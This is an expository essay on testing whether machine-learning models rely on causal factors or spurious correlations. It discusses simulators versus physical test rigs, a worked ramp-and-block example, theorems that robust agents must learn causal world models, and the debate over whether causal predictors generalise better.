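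MPI3D allows a different comparison because it contains both photographs and renderings of objects on a robot's finger, and both versions vary the same factors. Schott and colleagues found that ResNet50 did best on interpolation and worst on extrapolation in both versions, and that all these scores were far below those on a random split. An experiment using only renderings would thus have led to much the same conclusion as one using only photographs.

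But those scores come from separate networks, each trained and tested on a single kind of image, so they don't measure how well a network trained on photographs would do on renderings. In *PUG*, accuracy on photographs predicted accuracy on renderings poorly.

### Why the same ranking can hide different error rates

Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in a simulator but 60%, 40% and 20% on real data. The models rank in the same order on both, so the rank correlation is 1, but the best model's error rate rises from 10% in the simulator to 40% on real data. A factory manager could use the simulated scores to choose between the models, but not to decide whether the best one is reliable enough to use.

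A test of causes and correlations measures how much a model's answers depend on a factor. That dependence must carry over to real inputs, and equal error rates on simulated and real data are not enough to show that it does. For example, a model might rely on colour in the simulator because the renderer draws steel and rubber with almost the same texture, but ignore the colour of real blocks if their difference in texture is easy to see. Its accuracy could still be the same in both settings if real photographs are harder for other reasons, such as blur.

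The most useful check is to repeat a few of the interventions on real objects. If repainting a block changes the model's answer in 38% of simulated pairs, the tester could photograph 50 real blocks in both colours and count how often the answer changes. If the true share were also 38%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish strong reliance on colour from an effect of 5%, but not to confirm the exact figure.

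### Physical test rigs

A tester can also build a physical apparatus with known causal relationships, such as the Causal Chamber by Gamella and colleagues, in which the tester controls how the variables affect each other. A rig for the ramp might have a motor to set the slope, interchangeable blocks, an adjustable lamp and a camera. The tester could choose all the settings at random, as in a simulator, so that colour and friction would be unrelated in the test data.

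The rig's main advantage is that real physics determines the outcome. It has no time steps that could produce wrong labels and no renderer that could leave telltale patterns. Its data also include dust, vibration and camera noise, which a simulator may leave out or imitate badly.

A rig is much slower, though. If each run takes 30 seconds, the full grid of one million cases takes almost a year, compared with less than twelve days in a simulator that needs one second per case. Exact matched pairs are also impossible, because nobody can put a block back in the same position with the same vibrations and camera noise. Repeated sliding may wear the ramp smooth, which would change the friction during the test. The experimenter may also overlook a cause, such as humidity. Many situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car, don't fit on a laboratory bench or would be too dangerous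 to stage.

A single rig may also be unrepresentative of other real systems. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) describes how Lohse and Wahl compared data from a Causal Chamber with measurements of river flow, where the direction of the water indicates which stations affect which. The two data sets were at opposite extremes in how well sorting the variables by variance or by predictability matched the causal order. A causal discovery algorithm that relies on such sorting could therefore succeed on one real data set and fail on the other.

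## What passing or failing shows about a model

The meaning of a test result depends on how the model was trained and what the tester changed. The table compares nine of the tests on these points.

| Test | What varied | Did the testers train the model? | How the test differed from training | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulig and colleagues, digits | Six factors, such as shape and hue | Yes | Pairings that were absent or rare | Naming the wrong class of a factor |
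| Schott and colleagues, objects | Size, position, colour and others | Yes | New combinations and values | A larger error than on a random split |
| *PUG*, ImageNet objects | Background, size, texture, light | No | Renderings instead of photographs | Naming the wrong object |
| CoinRun | Position of the coin | Yes | Coin away from the end of the level | Reaching the end without the coin |
| SpurGen | Roadside objects, weather | No, they wrote its rules | No training data | An audit that misses a planted fault or raises a false alarm |
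| Kang and colleagues, balls | Radius and speed | Yes | Values outside the training range | A wrong velocity |
| Vafa and colleagues, orbits | Masses and orbits | Yes | New tasks with few labels | Grouping inputs by something other than their state |
| *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* | Rules and interventions | They fine-tuned it | New chains of rules | A wrong answer |
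| ReplaySCM | Interventions | No | A new causal model in each question | Rules that do not reproduce the tables |

SpurGen, from *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), tests an audit, while the other tests provide evidence about the model itself.

### What follows from a pass

Suppose a model passes the colour test on the ramp. The argument from this result runs as follows:

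1. The tester varied colour independently of everything that makes a block slide.
2. The model's accuracy did not change with colour.
3. Therefore the model does not rely on colour.

The second premise is too weak unless the tester uses matched pairs, and even those cover only the cases tested. If repainting would change the model's answer for 1% of blocks, a random sample of 300 pairs would still have a 5% chance of showing no change. A tester who finds no change can therefore conclude only that the model rarely relies on colour under the conditions sampled.

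A model can pass this test without using friction. Suppose the factory presses its steel blocks with sharp edges and moulds its rubber blocks with rounded ones, and the simulator copies both shapes. A model that relies only on edge shape will get all four pairings of colour and material right, and repainting a block will never change its answer. To detect this, the tester has to add edge shape to the list of factors and render rounded steel and sharp rubber blocks. If the test set pairs each edge shape equally often with each material, the model will score 50%.

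Passing therefore rules out reliance only on the factors that the test varied. In tests of language models, the factor left unvaried can be the variable names, as in *Caliper*. It can also be a trace left by the simulator, which can play the same role as the edges.

A model can also pass by losing information about colour. Eulig and colleagues object to recolouring training images at random for this reason, because it teaches a network to ignore colour even where it would be useful. If the factory began to mark oiled blocks with a blue stripe, such a network might not detect the stripe. Eulig and colleagues would prefer a network that represents colour separately and can use it when a task requires it.

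A model can also pass by memorising answers if its training data includes every case in the test. Suppose the training data covers every combination of five ramp angles (20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 degrees), four friction coefficients (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and two block colours. A model that stores the 40 answers will pass every test drawn from these combinations, including the colour test, without having learned how slope and friction combine.

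Testing new slopes may not expose a model that has memorized its training examples. If the model copies the answer for the nearest stored slope, it will be right on about 96% of slopes drawn evenly between 20 and 40 degrees, because most are far from the angle at which the block starts to slide. At 32 degrees, a block with a coefficient of 0.6 slides, but the model answers "stays" because that is the stored answer for 30 degrees. Testing slopes within one degree of the sliding angle separates this model from one that has learned the formula, because the copying model is right only about 55% of the time there.

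### What follows from a failure

If accuracy falls when the tester breaks the link between colour and material, this shows that the model relies on colour, but not that it can't use friction. When every steel block in training is grey and every rubber block is red, the colour rule and the friction rule fit the photographs equally well, as with the tied digits and hues. A model that then predicts that red steel will stay has shown a preference for colour, but it may still be able to learn the friction rule.

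One can test whether the network is unable to use the surface by training the same network on grey blocks only. If it learns to tell sliding blocks from the rest, it can use the surface when colour gives no information. A tester who can't retrain the model can show it blue blocks, which were absent from training. If it gets 90% of them right, it has learned something about material that the familiar colours override. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar colour may have stopped the model from recognising steel that it would otherwise recognise.

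The preference may also depend on the particular colours and surfaces. Eulig and colleagues chose the classes of each factor by intuition, and say their results don't measure how strong a shortcut a factor is in general. A network that relies on colour when the blocks are bright red and pale grey might rely on texture if both colours were dull.

A model can also fail although it uses the right variables, because it has learned the wrong function of them. Suppose the training slopes run from 20 to 35 degrees and the friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8, both spread evenly. A model might ignore colour and predict that a block slides if

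0.0224 × slope in degrees − 0.084 > friction

This straight line stays close to the curve tan(slope) over the training range, so the model is right 98.5% of the time there. But at 60 degrees, the line gives 1.26 and the tangent is 1.73, so the model will wrongly predict that any block with a friction coefficient between these values stays in place.

To separate this error from reliance on colour, a tester can take a grey block and a red copy, raise the slope in small steps, and record the angle at which the model's answer changes for each. If the angle differs between the copies, the model uses colour. If the angle is the same for both but wrong, the model has learned the wrong function. For example, with a friction coefficient of 1.5, the straight-line model changes its answer at 71 degrees for both colours instead of the correct 56 degrees. Adding steeper ramps to the training set could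 correct this, but adding red steel would not.

### When good performance requires a causal model

Testers can never be sure they have considered every factor. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that does well under every intervention of a certain kind must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

In their setting, an agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on the environment. The main assumptions are:

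- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, and it includes every common cause of those variables.
- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff. Predicting whether a block will slide meets this condition, but pushing the block does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
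- The agent does well under all "local" interventions and all mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by painting every block red or adding five degrees to every slope. A mixture applies several interventions with chosen probabilities. Hiding part of the agent's input also counts.

If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the payoff. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never the average payoff. If the agent's average payoff under each intervention is at most δ below the best possible, its decisions are enough to identify an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error in this model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit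 weak causal links.

The proof looks for the mixtures at which the best decision changes. On the ramp, suppose the agent bets on a block from the factory without seeing it. A correct bet on "slides" pays 1 and a correct bet on "stays" pays 2, so "slides" is the better bet if its probability exceeds 2/3. The tester announces that the block will be made of steel with probability p, and that otherwise someone will paint it red and leave its material alone. If a block painted red slides with probability s, the agent should switch to "slides" when

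p + (1 − p)s = 2/3

An agent that knows paint has no effect on sliding uses s = 0.5 and switches at p = 0.33. An agent that treats painting a block red the same as seeing a red block uses s = 0.05 and switches at p = 0.65. The tester can therefore calculate from the switching point what effect the agent assumes painting has. The wrong assumption also lowers the second agent's earnings. At p = 0.5, it bets on "stays" and earns 0.5 on average, when betting on "slides" would earn 0.75.

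Other mixtures reveal other parts of the model. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the intuition by working backwards from the payoff. The agent has to know how the payoff's direct causes affect the payoff, then how those causes are affected by their own causes, and so on. The theorem implies that one could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent stores a graph anywhere.

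### Why a finite test is not enough

A test can include only some of the infinitely many mixtures, but that alone would not matter much. For example, if the tester tried p at intervals of 0.1 and the agent switched between 0.3 and 0.4, s would have to lie between 0.44 and 0.52, which would rule out the colour rule.

The larger gap is that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires interventions on every variable that affects the payoff, including hidden ones, whereas a test varies only the factors on the tester's list. The theorem also requires a small loss under each intervention, but a high average score can hide a large loss under one of them. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish which part.

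The third assumption also excludes the simplest version of the ramp test. If a photograph clearly shows the slope and the surface, the best rule for predicting whether a block slides is tan(slope) > friction, however the factory distributes its materials and colours. A perfect score would then be evidence that the model learned that rule, but not that it knows why most red blocks are rubber.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, for example when colour and material always coincide.

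### Later versions of the theorem

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and handles tools. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the assumption that the agent knows which change has occurred. The agent must then infer the change from its own experience, so its memory must contain the relevant information about the world.

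Another version replaces interventions with goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

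For P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.073. The method again looks for a switching point, by offering the agent a choice between goals such as "at most 40 successes in 100 attempts" and "more than 40" and varying the cutoff.

This version needs only about n such choices for each transition, so a finite test can cover them all if the environment is small and fully visible. With 10 states, two actions and n = 100, there are 200 possible transitions and about 20,000 choices to test. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. For P = 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices can be optimal for goals one step ahead and still reveal nothing about these probabilities.

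Their proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that good average performance over a suitable set of goals is enough, which is closer to what a test score measures. The resulting model is accurate on average, but individual probabilities may be far off.

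Nayebi's result covers interventions but not, in general, counterfactuals. Suppose half of all blocks fall when pushed from the left, and half fall when pushed from the right. The same blocks might fall both times, or each block might fall only one way, so these figures don't determine whether a block that fell when pushed from the left would also have fallen when pushed from the right. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must learn distinctions its goals never test, which is the problem of the unvaried factor again.

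Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that it is unrealistic to expect good performance on every goal. They prove this for agents that choose each action using only the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is optimal, then for any fixed fraction of the best possible performance, there is a sufficiently long goal on which the agent falls below that fraction. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In the example with P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, their error bound is 0.019 instead of 0.073. The procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, which is available in a simulator but often unknown elsewhere. A certificate for one transition does not extend to others, so an agent that knows what happens when it pushes a steel block may still be wrong about what happens when it pushes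 a rubber one.

### When a correlation is the best guide

A model that fails the colour test may still be the best one for the factory. Suppose the photographs are so blurred that a block's surface identifies its material correctly only 80% of the time, regardless of colour, while colour identifies it correctly 95% of the time. Whenever the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so the best model always follows colour and scores 95%, compared with 80% for a model that uses only the surface.

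Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found the same advantage in real data. For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they trained models on one group of people or places and tested them on another. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate in the new setting than models limited to features that cause the outcome. For diabetes, the causal features included education and past smoking, but not high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause. In general, adding effects of the outcome improved predictions.

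The causal models in the comparison had much less information. For predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, for example, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of the 7,491 features as clearly causal. Models that also used arguably causal features did better, but no better than models that used every feature. In theory, causal models give the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute this, but they doubt that ordinary tabular data changes in that way.

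In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the data did not meet the theory's conditions. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many supposedly causal features changed their relationship with the outcome between settings, perhaps because of unmeasured confounders, while many of the other features did not. The models that used all the features therefore had more stable information to draw on, and their success is not evidence against using causes that are known and measured.

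Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal model wins:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and a and b are fixed weights. When s was 1 in both training and test, a model that used x and r did better than one that used only x. When s changed to −1 in the test, the model that used only x did better. But if we read the equation as a structural assignment, r is also a cause of y, because setting r changes y. The simulation therefore shows that it is risky to rely on a relationship whose sign can change, whether or not that relationship is causal.

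The argument for relying on correlations holds only if that doesn't happen too often. If a share q of the blocks came from a second factory with the colours reversed, the colour rule would score 95% − 90% × q on the blurred photographs. The surface rule would do better if q exceeded one sixth. Future values of q can't be estimated from the first factory's past data.

The defence also fails when using the model changes the correlation, as with the planner that waited for its own brake light. A manager who noticed that the model predicts red blocks will stay might paint all the blocks red to stop them from sliding. The model would then predict that every block will stay, but half of them would slide.
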